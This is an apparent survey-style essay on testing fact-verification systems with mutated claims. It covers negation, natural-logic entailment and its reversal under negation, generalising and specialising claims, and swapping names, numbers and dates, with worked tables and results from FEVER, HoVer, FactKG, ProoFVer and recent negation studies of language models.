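Many readers would disagree with the FactKG label for "not built by Meyer Werft in New York". They would take "not" to deny the whole statement and call the claim true, because nobody built the ship in New York. The label is right only if "not" applies to the builder alone.

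The last few Samsung labels are harder to defend. In the graph, Papenburg is the location of the company, so replacing Meyer Werft with Samsung makes two facts false: that Samsung built the ship and that Samsung is in Papenburg. The rule requires a negation for each. But English readers will take "in Papenburg" to describe where the ship was built. On that reading, "not built by Samsung in Papenburg" is true whether "not" covers the whole claim or just the builder, yet its label is "refuted". "Not built by Samsung, not in Papenburg" wrongly denies that the ship was built in Papenburg, yet its label is "supported". A verifier that read the sentences this way would be marked wrong on both.

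For claims about a single fact, Kim and colleagues had another model write 100 opposing versions and reversed the label. They kept only versions that named the same entities, contained a word such as "not" or "never", and were classified by an entailment model as contradicting the original in both directions. This filter cannot distinguish contradictories from contraries, which also exclude each other but can both be false. A negation of a refuted claim can therefore pass the filter with the wrong label.

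Checking a claim about an unnamed company requires searching the graph. "AIDAstella was built by a company, not in Papenburg" counts as supported if the graph lists a builder with a location other than Papenburg. If a builder had two listed locations, one of them Papenburg, both the claim and its negation would be supported. In another example, the researchers avoid this problem by checking that the builder has no link to the named city.

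FactKG has 15,613 negated claims. Kim and colleagues adapted an earlier system called GEAR and trained it on the dataset. It judged 79.4% of the negated test claims correctly, compared with 77.7% of all test claims. BERT, trained on the claims alone, reached 63.6% on the negated ones, so the evidence clearly helped. But GEAR's training claims were labelled by the same rules as the test claims, so its score may partly reflect how well it had learned FactKG's conventions about scope, including those that ordinary readers would reject.

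### Consistency between a claim and its negation

A verifier's answers to a claim and its negation can reveal a mistake even if nobody knows the correct verdict. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism, so one of those answers must be wrong.

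The survey takes this case from Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, who turned the idea into a general test. Their models answer yes or no to questions about facts, with relevant facts from a knowledge graph as context. Writing f(p) for the model's answer to p, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the conditions for consistency are:

- *Negation:* f(not p) = 1 − f(p).
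- *Conjunction:* f(p and q) = 1 exactly when f(p) = 1 and f(q) = 1.
- *Disjunction:* f(p or q) = 1 exactly when f(p) = 1 or f(q) = 1, or both.

They built three datasets from knowledge graphs and found that existing language models often broke these conditions, especially on questions that combined several facts. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task, made the answers more consistent. They tested small models such as Gemma-2B, as well as Llama-2 70B and GPT-4o, which are also well behind the models of late 2026.

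A model can be consistent and still be wrong both times, for example if it denies that an albatross is an organism and affirms that it is not one. But consistency and accuracy constrain each other. When a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to a claim and its contradictory, exactly one answer is wrong. If this happens for a fraction i of the pairs, the model's accuracy over all the questions is at most 1 − i/2. A model that contradicts itself on a fifth of the pairs can therefore still be right 90% of the time.

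In most of their experiments, however, Ghosh and colleagues do not add a negation to the claim. They replace the second entity in a fact, treating "AIDAstella was built by Samsung" as the negation of "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft". These claims are contraries at best, because both would be false if a third company had built the ship. Where a relation can have several correct answers, as with the teams a footballer has played for, both claims may be true. The test works as a yes-or-no task because the graph contains one fact and lacks the other, but a model can pass it by comparing names, without interpreting "not". In one additional experiment, the researchers did negate FEVER claims by hand and tested Gemma-2B on them.

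The conditions for conjunction and disjunction must also change when "not enough information" is a possible verdict. Suppose the evidence is that exactly one of Lind's two medals was gold. It settles neither "Her first medal was gold" nor "Her second medal was gold", but it supports "Her first or second medal was gold" and refutes "Both her medals were gold". So the verdicts for the parts don't always determine the verdict for the whole. Evidence still supports a conjunction exactly when it supports both parts, and refutes a disjunction exactly when it refutes both.

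Some researchers have tried to repair inconsistent answers without retraining the model. The survey describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stores a model's answers and uses a logic solver to change those that conflict with the rest. It can also include relevant earlier answers when it asks the model a new question. This might fix the albatross case, but the solver needs a basis for choosing between the two answers. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, making its answers consistent could make more of them wrong.

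### How recent language models respond to negation

Earlier language models often ignored negation. In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), models from the GPT-Neo and OPT families completed factual statements, some of them negated. Larger models were less sensitive to the negation, and the best of the GPT-Neo models was the smallest, with 125 million parameters. The paper attributes this to larger models memorising more of their training data, so that they give a familiar sentence its usual ending even when it contains "not".

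In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions instead of claims. They took questions from six existing benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which "Paris" is a correct answer and "Madrid" is not. The set has 105,048 examples, and the researchers checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous.

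They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly repeated its answer to the negated one:

| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |

Within the Gemma 3 family, the larger models did better, the reverse of the 2023 result. But the six open models still repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find Madrid easy to exclude.

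Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the models for an explanation. They found that negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens those that promote a default answer of the same type, such as another city. The model doesn't identify which answer to exclude, so it fails when the weakening is too slight or when the default is the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, when the model answered correctly, the share of one component's attention that went to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the original question to 8.6% in the negated one. When the model repeated its original answer, that share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

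*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 study of three smaller models, used classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In Mistral-7B, the classifiers still worked on negated statements for four topics but barely worked on a fifth, a collection of general facts. A model may therefore have usable information about whether a negated statement is true even if its answer is wrong, though this seems to depend on the topic.

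The repetition rates are not error rates for fact verification. A model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain has to come up with one of countless correct answers, while a verifier only chooses among three verdicts, usually with the evidence in front of it. But a verifier could make a similar mistake. If a negation only weakens a model's initial response to a sentence, the model could still answer "supported" when the evidence closely matches the rest of a negated claim.

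The study also shows how training on negation can go wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning on one of the benchmarks, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 86.5% of negated questions from the other five, up from 46.9%. But it had come to rely on a small set of replacement answers. On questions where its most common replacement was the original answer, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. A training method that Yoon and colleagues designed to push harder against confident answers raised this figure to 40.2%. A verifier trained on negated claims could similarly learn to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contains "not", which would be right for most negated claims in FEVER.

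### Negated claims that people find unclear

Errors on claims that people can't agree on shouldn't count against a verifier. FEVER annotators rejected negated claims as ambiguous more often than unmutated ones, but most negated claims were clear enough to label. The rejection rates don't show how many of the remaining claims a typical reader would judge correctly.

Some ambiguities come from scope. "All of Marta Lind's medals were not gold" can mean that none of them was gold or that at least one wasn't. If she won one gold and one silver, the evidence refutes the first reading and supports the second. Other ambiguities come from conventions that readers may not know. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators should ignore differences in tense that don't affect the meaning and accept "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" even though he is dead. The verdict for "Neil Armstrong is not an astronaut" should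 then be "refuted", but a reader who takes the present tense literally would say it is true.

A negated claim can also be true and still mislead. Suppose the evidence gives Lind's full record, with two medals in sailing and no other events. It supports "Marta Lind did not win an Olympic medal in rowing", but someone who read only that claim might assume that she was a rower. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, argues that fact-checking systems based on formal logic will miss such misleading claims, because people routinely infer more than strictly follows. The instructions to annotators in a mutation test must therefore specify whether to judge a claim's literal meaning or what readers would take from it.

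People also have difficulty with negation, but that doesn't fully excuse the models' errors. The 2026 paper on controlled reformulations reports that its results on nested negation match earlier findings about people, but that the effect is substantially larger in language models. A plain "did not" in a short claim about one fact is also far easier to interpret than the nested examples, so human difficulty is a weaker excuse for errors on such claims.

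Test builders can remove most of the ambiguity about scope by putting "It is not true that" before the whole claim. If the original claim is clear, this produces its contradictory. But people rarely write claims this way, and a verifier that handles this phrase correctly might still misinterpret a "not" in the middle of a sentence.

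## Making a claim more general or more specific

Negating a claim reverses the correct verdict. Making a claim more general or more specific has a weaker effect, because each change can shift the correct verdict in only one direction, and often the verdict stays the same.

A mutated claim is *more general* than the original if the original entails it, and *more specific* if it entails the original. Thorne and colleagues defined the two mutations this way for FEVER's annotators, and Jiang and colleagues did the same for HoVer. For example, "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals" can become the more general "Marta Lind won an Olympic medal" or the more specific "Marta Lind won two Olympic gold medals".

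Changing a number or adding a detail can make a claim more general or more specific, and so can replacing a noun or verb. In HoVer's guidelines, "1907" becomes "the early 1900s" in a more general claim, and "artist" becomes "muralist" in a more specific one. FEVER's annotators agreed that anyone who won an award was also nominated for it, so replacing "won" with "was nominated for" makes a claim more general.

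### How the verdict can change

If Lind won two gold medals, she won two medals, and if she won two medals, she won at least one. The specific claim is therefore true in the fewest situations and the general claim in the most.

A more general version of a claim is true whenever the original is, so evidence that supports the original also supports the general version. A more specific version is false whenever the original is, so evidence that refutes the original also refutes the specific version. If the evidence doesn't settle the original, then the original is true in some situations that fit the evidence and false in others. The general version is true in at least some of those situations, so the evidence can't refute it, and the specific version is false in at least some, so the evidence can't support it.

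| Verdict for the original | More general version | More specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Any of the three |
| Refuted | Any of the three | Refuted |
| Not enough information | Supported or not enough information | Refuted or not enough information |

For each mutation, different evidence about Lind produces every combination the table allows. As in FEVER, "two medals" means at least two.

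| Evidence | Original: two medals | More general: a medal | More specific: two gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind won two Olympic gold medals. | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Lind won two Olympic medals in sailing. | Supported | Supported | Not enough information |
| Lind won one gold, one silver and no other Olympic medal. | Supported | Supported | Refuted |
| Lind won exactly one Olympic medal. | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
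| Lind never won more than one Olympic medal. | Refuted | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Lind never won an Olympic medal. | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Lind won an Olympic medal in 2012. | Not enough information | Supported | Not enough information |
| Lind competed at two Olympics. | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Lind never won Olympic gold. | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refuted |

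A test builder can label a mutated claim by rule in only two cases, when generalising a supported claim or specialising a refuted one. In other cases, someone has to check the evidence. One HoVer claim mentions a film that the actor Roger Yuan "appeared in", and an annotator changed this to "starred in". The evidence says only that he appeared in *Shanghai Noon*, so the new claim is not supported. But another article names him among the stars of *Once Upon a Time in Vietnam*, so "starred in" is correct for that film. HoVer's guidelines discouraged writers from looking up the details they added, so they often couldn't have known the resulting verdict.

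We can simplify the table by ranking the verdicts from "refuted" (lowest) through "not enough information" to "supported" (highest). Making a claim more general never lowers its correct verdict, and making it more specific never raises it. We can therefore test a verifier without labels. If it returns "supported" for two gold medals but "not enough information" for one medal, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the evidence was.

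The same rule holds for probabilities, since a claim can't be more probable than something it entails. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to test models' confidence on two-step questions. A model has to get both steps right, so it should be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when it is given the answer to the first. The rule also explains why the table still holds under FEVER's looser standard of "strong reason to believe". Anyone with strong reason to believe that Lind won two medals has at least as strong a reason to believe that she won one.

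General claims cause a different problem for tests that also grade the evidence a system selects. An expert annotator found 34 sentences that support "Akshay Kumar is an actor", most of them about his film roles. Thorne and colleagues report that claims like this account for most of the cases in which ordinary annotators missed much of the evidence. A system can cite a sentence that supports such a claim and get no credit because the annotators had not recorded it.

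### Natural logic

Thorne and colleagues based FEVER's mutation types on the natural logic in *NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014), a system for checking common-sense statements such as "not all birds can fly". The system edits the words of a sentence directly, without first translating them into formal symbols. Each edit replaces, adds or removes a word, and the logic classifies the edit by comparing the sets of things the old and new words refer to.

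| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The two sets are the same | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | The first set lies inside the second | cat, animal |
| Reverse entailment | The first set contains the second | animal, mouse |
| Negation | Everything is in exactly one of the sets | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | Nothing is in both, and some things are in neither | cat, dog |
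| Cover | Everything is in at least one, and some things are in both | animal, nonhuman |
| Independence | None of the above | cat, friendly |

Negation and alternation correspond to contradictories and contraries. Forward entailment makes a claim more general, at least in a simple sentence. "Lind owns a cat" entails "Lind owns an animal" because every cat is an animal.

Angeli and Manning gave their system a database of 270 million short facts and tested it on 1,378 statements, half of them true. It found support for 49% of the true ones, compared with 12% for a search for the exact statement. About 91% of the statements it accepted were true. This was a good result for 2014, but the system had no way to use facts about parts and wholes, which matter for claims about places.

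### Why negation reverses the direction

Replacing a word with a broader one makes a negated claim more specific. "Lind did not win a medal" entails "Lind did not win a gold medal", but not vice versa.

Everyone who has visited London has visited the UK, so "Lind visited London" entails "Lind visited the UK". Negation reverses the direction of the entailment. Anyone who has never visited the UK has never visited London, so "Lind did not visit the UK" entails "Lind did not visit London".

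| Evidence | Lind did not visit London. | Lind did not visit the UK. |
|---|---|---|
| Lind has never been to the UK. | Supported | Supported |
| Lind has been to Edinburgh but never to London. | Supported | Refuted |
| Lind has never been to London. | Supported | Not enough information |
| Lind has been to London. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Lind has been to the UK. | Not enough information | Refuted |

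A program that treats every broader word as a generalisation will mislabel some of these claims. In the second row, it would change "London" to "the UK" and keep the verdict "supported", even though the evidence refutes the new claim.

People can make the same mistake when they follow instructions literally. Jiang and colleagues told annotators to make a claim more general by deleting information. But deleting "in rowing" from "Lind did not win an Olympic medal in rowing" makes the claim more specific by the entailment definition, because it then means that she did not win an Olympic medal in any sport.

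Some words other than "not" also reverse the direction. In the next table, each new claim replaces "gold medal" with "medal", or "gold medallist" with "medallist".

| Original claim | New claim | The new claim is |
|---|---|---|
| Lind won a gold medal. | Lind won a medal. | More general |
| Lind did not win a gold medal. | Lind did not win a medal. | More specific |
| Every sailor won a gold medal. | Every sailor won a medal. | More general |
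| Every gold medallist was a sailor. | Every medallist was a sailor. | More specific |
| Few sailors won a gold medal. | Few sailors won a medal. | More specific |
| No sailor failed to win a gold medal. | No sailor failed to win a medal. | More general |
| Exactly two sailors won a gold medal. | Exactly two sailors won a medal. | Neither |

"Every" reverses the direction of entailment only for the group it introduces. If every medallist was a sailor, so was every gold medallist. "Few" reverses it for what the group did. "Few sailors won a medal" entails "Few sailors won gold", because the sailors who won gold can't outnumber those who won any medal. It also entails "Few Norwegian sailors won a medal" if "few" means a small number, but not if it means a small proportion, since most of the Norwegian sailors might have won one.

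Two reversals cancel out, as in the claim about sailors who failed to win. Angeli and Manning's system therefore counts the reversing words that apply to each word it edits. When the number is odd, the system swaps forward entailment with reverse entailment and alternation with cover, and leaves the other relations unchanged.

One of their examples combines these rules to show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". Changing "cat" to "dog" makes the sentence false, because nothing is both a cat and a dog. Adding "not" makes it true again. Changing "dog" to "poodle" would normally make the claim more specific and leave its truth open, but after "not" it makes the claim more general, so the sentence stays true.

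### The line between "refuted" and "not enough information"

When a refuted claim becomes more general, any verdict is possible, and people find it hard to choose between "refuted" and "not enough information". Jiang and colleagues give the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". Their evidence says that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (The film actually came out in 2008, but the verdict depends only on the evidence.)

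The correct verdict is "not enough information", even though "English" seems to contradict "American". The claim doesn't say which film it means, and Bale could have starred in another 2010 film by an American. The evidence would refute the claim only if it covered all of Bale's films from that year.

Evidence that *The Dark Knight* had an English director refutes the claim "An American directed *The Dark Knight*", provided that the annotator assumes one director with one nationality. Replacing the title with "a 2010 movie starring Christian Bale" makes the claim more general, and the conflict between "English" and "American" is no longer enough to decide the verdict.

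Natural logic can also get this wrong, because its rules treat two sentences as incompatible if they differ only by incompatible words. Angeli and Manning warn that this is too optimistic. "All cats like milk" is incompatible with "all cats hate milk", but some cats can like milk while others hate it. "A 2010 movie" works like "some cats", because one 2010 movie can have an English director and another an American one.

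FEVER's annotators had to agree on rules for similar cases. They decided that a list of someone's films or jobs isn't necessarily complete, so an article that calls a person an actor doesn't refute the claim that they were a lawyer. To refute a claim that someone was in a film, they needed evidence that the person was born after its release or made their acting debut at least a few years later. HoVer's annotators also had a long list of rules, but still disagreed so often that Jiang and colleagues merged the two verdicts.

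Whether one claim about a place entails another can depend on geography as well as on the meanings of words. HoVer's labellers could use their knowledge of English, for example that a team's captain is its leader, but not encyclopedic knowledge, so Jiang and colleagues didn't let writers change "Manhattan" to "New York". If the evidence supported the original claim but didn't include Manhattan's location, labellers would have to mark the new claim "not enough information", and a verifier that used outside information about the location to label the claim as supported would be marked wrong.

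The ban didn't remove every such case. One HoVer claim is that two colleges are in Pennsylvania, but according to the evidence, one is in Illinois and the other is in Vermont. Jiang and colleagues classify the claim as ambiguous because refuting it requires outside knowledge of where those states are.

FEVER allowed changes that rely on outside knowledge. For example, it made "Barack Obama toured the UK" more specific by saying that he made a state visit to London, which relies on knowing that London is in the UK. Even with that knowledge, the new claim doesn't entail the original, because a visit to London alone isn't a tour of the country.

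Even given that London is in the UK, whether a claim about London entails the same claim about the UK depends on the verb. The rule for cats and animals doesn't automatically apply, because London is a part of the UK, not a kind of UK. Visiting London entails visiting the UK, but governing London doesn't entail governing the UK.

### ProoFVer: deriving the verdict from a proof

Natural logic can also be part of a verifier. In 2021, most verifiers were neural networks that gave a verdict without showing how they reached it. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) instead has a language model write a proof, then uses fixed rules to turn the proof into a verdict.

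The model reads the claim and the retrieved evidence, then works through the claim from left to right. For each phrase, it copies a corresponding phrase from the evidence and names the natural-logic relation between them. The software lets the model copy only words in the claim or the evidence, so it can't make up a quotation. If the evidence contains nothing corresponding to a phrase, the model can record that.

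The rules come from NaturalLI. Angeli and Manning had shown that a program following a series of edits needs to remember only whether the sentence is now true, false or unknown, and Krishna and colleagues replaced these with the three verdicts. The verdict starts as "supported" and is updated after each phrase:

| Evidence phrase, compared with the claim phrase | If the verdict so far is "supported" | If the verdict so far is "refuted" |
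|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (equivalence) | Supported | Refuted |
| More specific (forward entailment) | Supported | Not enough information |
| More general (reverse entailment) | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Exact opposite (negation) | Refuted | Supported |
| Incompatible (alternation) | Refuted | Not enough information |
| Unrelated (independence) | Not enough information | Not enough information |

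Once the verdict is "not enough information", it stays there. Krishna and colleagues left out the cover relation because it is rare.

For example, evidence that Southampton F.C. is a professional association football club supports the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team", because the names match and the evidence phrase is more specific than "soccer team". For the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually", the evidence is that the castle *attracts* that many visitors. "Feeds" and "attracts" are unrelated, so the verdict is "not enough information" even though everything else matches.

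The rows for more specific and more general phrases follow from the entailment table. If the evidence phrase is more specific, the claim generalises the evidence, so a supported claim stays supported but the verdict on a refuted claim becomes undetermined. ProoFVer returns "not enough information" wherever the table doesn't determine the verdict, because it has already matched the phrase with the best evidence it could find.

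FEVER comes without proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated them for its training claims using a word aligner, dictionaries and databases. They discarded any proof that led to the wrong verdict, which usually left two candidates. They chose between these by looking up which mutation the FEVER annotator had applied. When they chose arbitrarily instead, accuracy on the development set was 58.3%, compared with 80.2% for the full method.

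The table compares ProoFVer with two neural classifiers of the time, CorefBERT and KGAT. All three used the same retrieval method for the FEVER test set. Schuster and colleagues designed the claims in Symmetric FEVER so that a verifier can't succeed by relying on surface cues.

| Measure | ProoFVer | CorefBERT | KGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the FEVER test set | 79.3% | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on Symmetric FEVER | 81.7% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
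| The same, after further training on similar claims | 85.9% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy on FEVER's development set after that training, with correct evidence supplied | 86.4% | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| "Supported" or "refuted" verdicts changed by superfluous evidence | 6.2% | 10.3% | 12.4% |

With a better retriever, ProoFVer reached 79.5% accuracy, the highest on the FEVER leaderboard at the time. An ordinary classifier with the same retriever scored 79.2%, so the proofs added little to accuracy on FEVER itself. They helped much more on Symmetric FEVER. Further training nearly eliminated this advantage, but the two classifiers ProoFVer was compared with lost more than nine points on the original FEVER claims, while ProoFVer lost less than three.

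The proofs also made ProoFVer easier to understand. People who saw a proof, with the relations put into plain English, predicted its verdict correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for people who saw only the retrieved evidence.

Some of ProoFVer's errors come from updating the verdict one phrase at a time. The claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy" is false, because it is both. ProoFVer treated "neither" and "nor" as two separate negations, which cancelled out, and answered "supported". Another claim said that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940, while the evidence gave 1945 to 1976. Either wrong date is enough to refute the claim. But ProoFVer moved to "refuted" at the first date and to "not enough information" at the second, because two incompatible replacements in a row don't normally settle anything. (If a medal isn't gold and a gold medal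 isn't bronze, the medal could still be bronze.)

In a third case, ProoFVer gave the same proof with and without the word "mistakenly" for a claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh".

Later systems needed far less training data. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) identified the relations by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of another. With only 32 training examples, its best version scored 70.3% on FEVER, about eight points below systems trained on more than 140,000. It also tried different ways of dividing up a claim, so it could compare the whole phrase "was incapable of writing" with "She also wrote four books". A system that treated "was incapable" and "of writing" separately would find both unrelated to the evidence.

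Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, developed a method that needs no natural-logic training data. They found that systems trained on such data transferred poorly to other subjects, and their method beat those systems on every dataset of real-world claims they tried. ProoFVer's results on FEVER may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would check real-world claims.

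### Few tests isolate these mutations

FEVER and HoVer both contain claims that were made more general or more specific, but the papers that introduced them don't report accuracy on these claims separately. For example, Jiang and colleagues break down HoVer's results by the number of articles needed to verify a claim. A verifier could therefore do well on either dataset while consistently accepting claims that add a detail the evidence doesn't support.

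FEVER may also contain few claims that test this. Aly, Strong and Vlachos wrote proofs by hand for 68 of its claims, with roughly equal numbers of each verdict. Only 16 of the 354 relations in those proofs were reverse entailment, the rarest of the six relation types, which applies when a phrase in the claim is more specific than the evidence.

Unsupported details are common in practice. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims that language models wrote and backed up with quotations. For most models, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims and rarely contradicted them, but they often did not support the whole claim. One of the paper's four categories of failure, "unsupported addition", covers claims where the quotation fully supports one part but not the rest.

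Researchers have tested the logic more directly in natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) found that diagnostic datasets for language understanding have consistently covered the effects of broader and narrower words. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses natural logic to alter sentences and derives each new label from the relation between the old and new versions. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) found that models that did well on large general benchmarks often failed on words that reverse the direction of the inference, though those models are now several generations old.

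In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) test negation but not the reversal. They gave seven small open models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a second statement must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Three models exceeded 85% accuracy on all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the two statements described different events, where the correct answer is "can't be determined".

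Doan and colleagues propose that the models first check whether both statements describe the same event, and compare the negations only if they do. This works for their test because the places are unrelated. It would fail when one place contains the other, as the UK contains London. If John did not visit the UK, then "John visited London" must be false, but a model that looked only for identical events would answer that the claim's truth can't be determined.

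Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent test for fact verification in *When Verification Fails*. They wrote false scientific claims in which the most prominent part is correct and the error lies in a less prominent part. They introduced the errors with operations such as "overgeneralization", which usually makes a claim more specific in the logical sense. For example, "all patients improved" overgeneralises from "all patients under 60 improved", but it is the stronger claim because it implies the original and the original does not imply it.

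Every model they tested rejected fewer of these claims than of ordinary false claims, which contain one obvious error such as a changed number. These are the results for three of the models on reports of clinical trials:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims with a less prominent error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
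| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

The gap was wider for claims about charts, where Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of the others. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently improve their results. They did better when Liu, Rao and colleagues also explained how the facts fit together, which suggests that the models had more trouble combining facts than finding them. Telling Gemini to accept only what the evidence positively supports made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

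The published scores combine overgeneralised claims with claims altered in other ways, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from overgeneralisation. Measuring this would require matched versions of each claim, one more general and one more specific, with evidence chosen to cover the rows of the entailment table. It would also require negated versions, to catch verifiers that treat a broader word as always making a claim more general.

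## Swapping names, numbers and dates

A swap replaces a name, number or date in a claim with a different one. The new claim's verdict usually depends on whether the old and new values could both be correct. The rules for general and specific claims usually don't settle it, because neither claim entails the other.

### One value or several

Suppose the evidence is "Marta Lind, a Norwegian citizen, was born in Bergen." It refutes "Marta Lind was born in Stockholm", because nobody is born in two cities. It doesn't settle "Marta Lind is a Swedish citizen", because she could be a citizen of both countries.

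A relation is *single-valued* if a subject can have only one value for it, as with a person's city of birth. If R is single-valued and R(x, y) means "x has relation R to y", then evidence for R(x, y) refutes R(x, z) for every z other than y. FEVER's guidelines contain a version of this rule. They allow annotators to refute a claim with information about a different entity if "only one entity is permitted", and give place of birth as an example.

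A person can hold more than one citizenship, so Thorne and colleagues wanted "not enough information" for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence only describes her as Colombian. Refuting the claim would require more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that she was denied Canadian citizenship. FEVEROUS has the opposite rule, so anyone who swaps nationalities in a test has to choose which rule to follow first.

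Language models acting as verifiers need similar instructions. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that generates an encyclopedia from a language model's knowledge, allows a verdict of "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement logically incompatible with the claim. In its example, the claim gives a founding date of 1850 and the evidence gives 1920. Without this rule, according to the project's documentation, a naive judge treats claims the evidence doesn't address as refuted, and so labels too many claims false.

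The table shows how the verdict depends on the relation and on the replacement.

| Evidence | Claim after the swap | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind was born in Bergen. | Lind was born in Stockholm. | Refuted | She has one city of birth |
| Lind was born in Bergen. | Lind was born in Norway. | Supported, given that Bergen is in Norway | The two places overlap |
| Lind is a Norwegian citizen. | Lind is a Swedish citizen. | Not enough information | She may have two citizenships |
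| Lind has a brother called Erik. | Lind has a brother called Jonas. | Not enough information | She may have two brothers |
| Lind was born in Bergen. | Berg was born in Bergen. | Not enough information | Many people share a birthplace |
| Lind was the first woman to win the race. | Berg was the first woman to win the race. | Refuted | Only one woman can be first |

The last two swaps change the subject of the claim, so what matters is whether two people can share the same value, not how many values Lind can have. The date also matters. A country has only one prime minister at a time, so evidence that names one refutes a claim about another only if the evidence and the claim concern the same date.

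Sometimes the single-valued relation that refutes a claim isn't the one the claim states. Thorne and colleagues give the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which they refute with a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. This refutes the claim, even without naming Fiji's largest island, because an island can't belong to both Hawaii and Fiji.

### Similar and dissimilar substitutes

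FEVER's annotators made both similar and dissimilar substitutions by changing a claim's verb or object and keeping its subject. In "Marta Lind was born in Bergen", replacing "Bergen" with "Stockholm" is a similar substitution, while replacing it with "1990" is a dissimilar one that still leaves a sensible sentence.

A similar substitute gives a different answer to the same question, so the evidence refutes the new claim if the question has only one answer. A dissimilar substitute usually answers a different question. For example, evidence of where Lind was born doesn't show what year she was born, and evidence that Obama toured the UK doesn't show whether he attended a dinner in Washington. Dissimilar substitution is therefore a poor way to produce refuted claims, though it can produce claims with the verdict "not enough information".

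Replacing a name, number or date with a similar one does not guarantee that the new claim is false, because some relations allow several correct values. This also applies to automatic methods that choose a substitute of the same type as the original name, such as the one in HoVer.

### Counts, measurements and dates

"Marta Lind won three awards" can mean she won at least three or exactly three. Suppose the evidence shows she won five in total.

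| Claim | At-least reading | Exact reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lind won three awards. | Supported | Refuted |
| Lind won five awards. | Supported | Supported |
| Lind won six awards. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Lind won only three awards. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Lind won more than three awards. | Supported | Supported |

FEVER's guidelines apply the at-least reading to Academy Awards but don't specify where else it applies. One of FEVER's example claims is "India borders 6 countries." If an annotator changed "6" to "4", the claim would be true under the at-least reading, although many readers would call it false. The reading makes even less sense for measurements, since people wouldn't normally describe a 330-metre tower as 200 metres tall.

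Rounding also needs a convention. A strict convention accepts a rounded number only if the exact figure rounds to it at the same precision, so 40.5 million could become "about 41 million" but not "about 45 million". In ordinary speech, "about" has no fixed margin, so a test is safer if the numbers in its true versions are well within any reasonable tolerance and those in its false versions are well outside it.

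Changing the unit in a claim preserves the verdict if the number is converted too, but can reverse it if the number stays the same. If Lind's boat is 4.7 metres long, it is 15.4 feet long, not 4.7 feet. Percentages are easier to get wrong. A rate that goes from 10% to 12% has risen by two percentage points, or 20 percent, so swapping "percentage points" and "percent" without changing the number makes a true claim false.

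Dates follow the same rule as names. Lind was born only once, so evidence that she was born in 1988 refutes the claim that she was born in 1990. But she could have won medals in both 2012 and 2016, so evidence that she won one in 2012 doesn't refute the claim that she won one in 2016. In FEVER's example, evidence that *Friends* ended in 2004 refutes the claim that David Schwimmer finished acting in the series in 2005, because a series has only one finale.

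Some claims allow more than one date for what seems to be a single event. FEVER's annotators could support "[Person] acted in [film] in 2009" with either the filming dates or the release date. If the film was shot in 2008 and released in 2009, both years are correct. A birth date can also depend on the calendar. George Washington was born on 22 February 1732 by the modern calendar but on 11 February 1731 by the one in use at the time.

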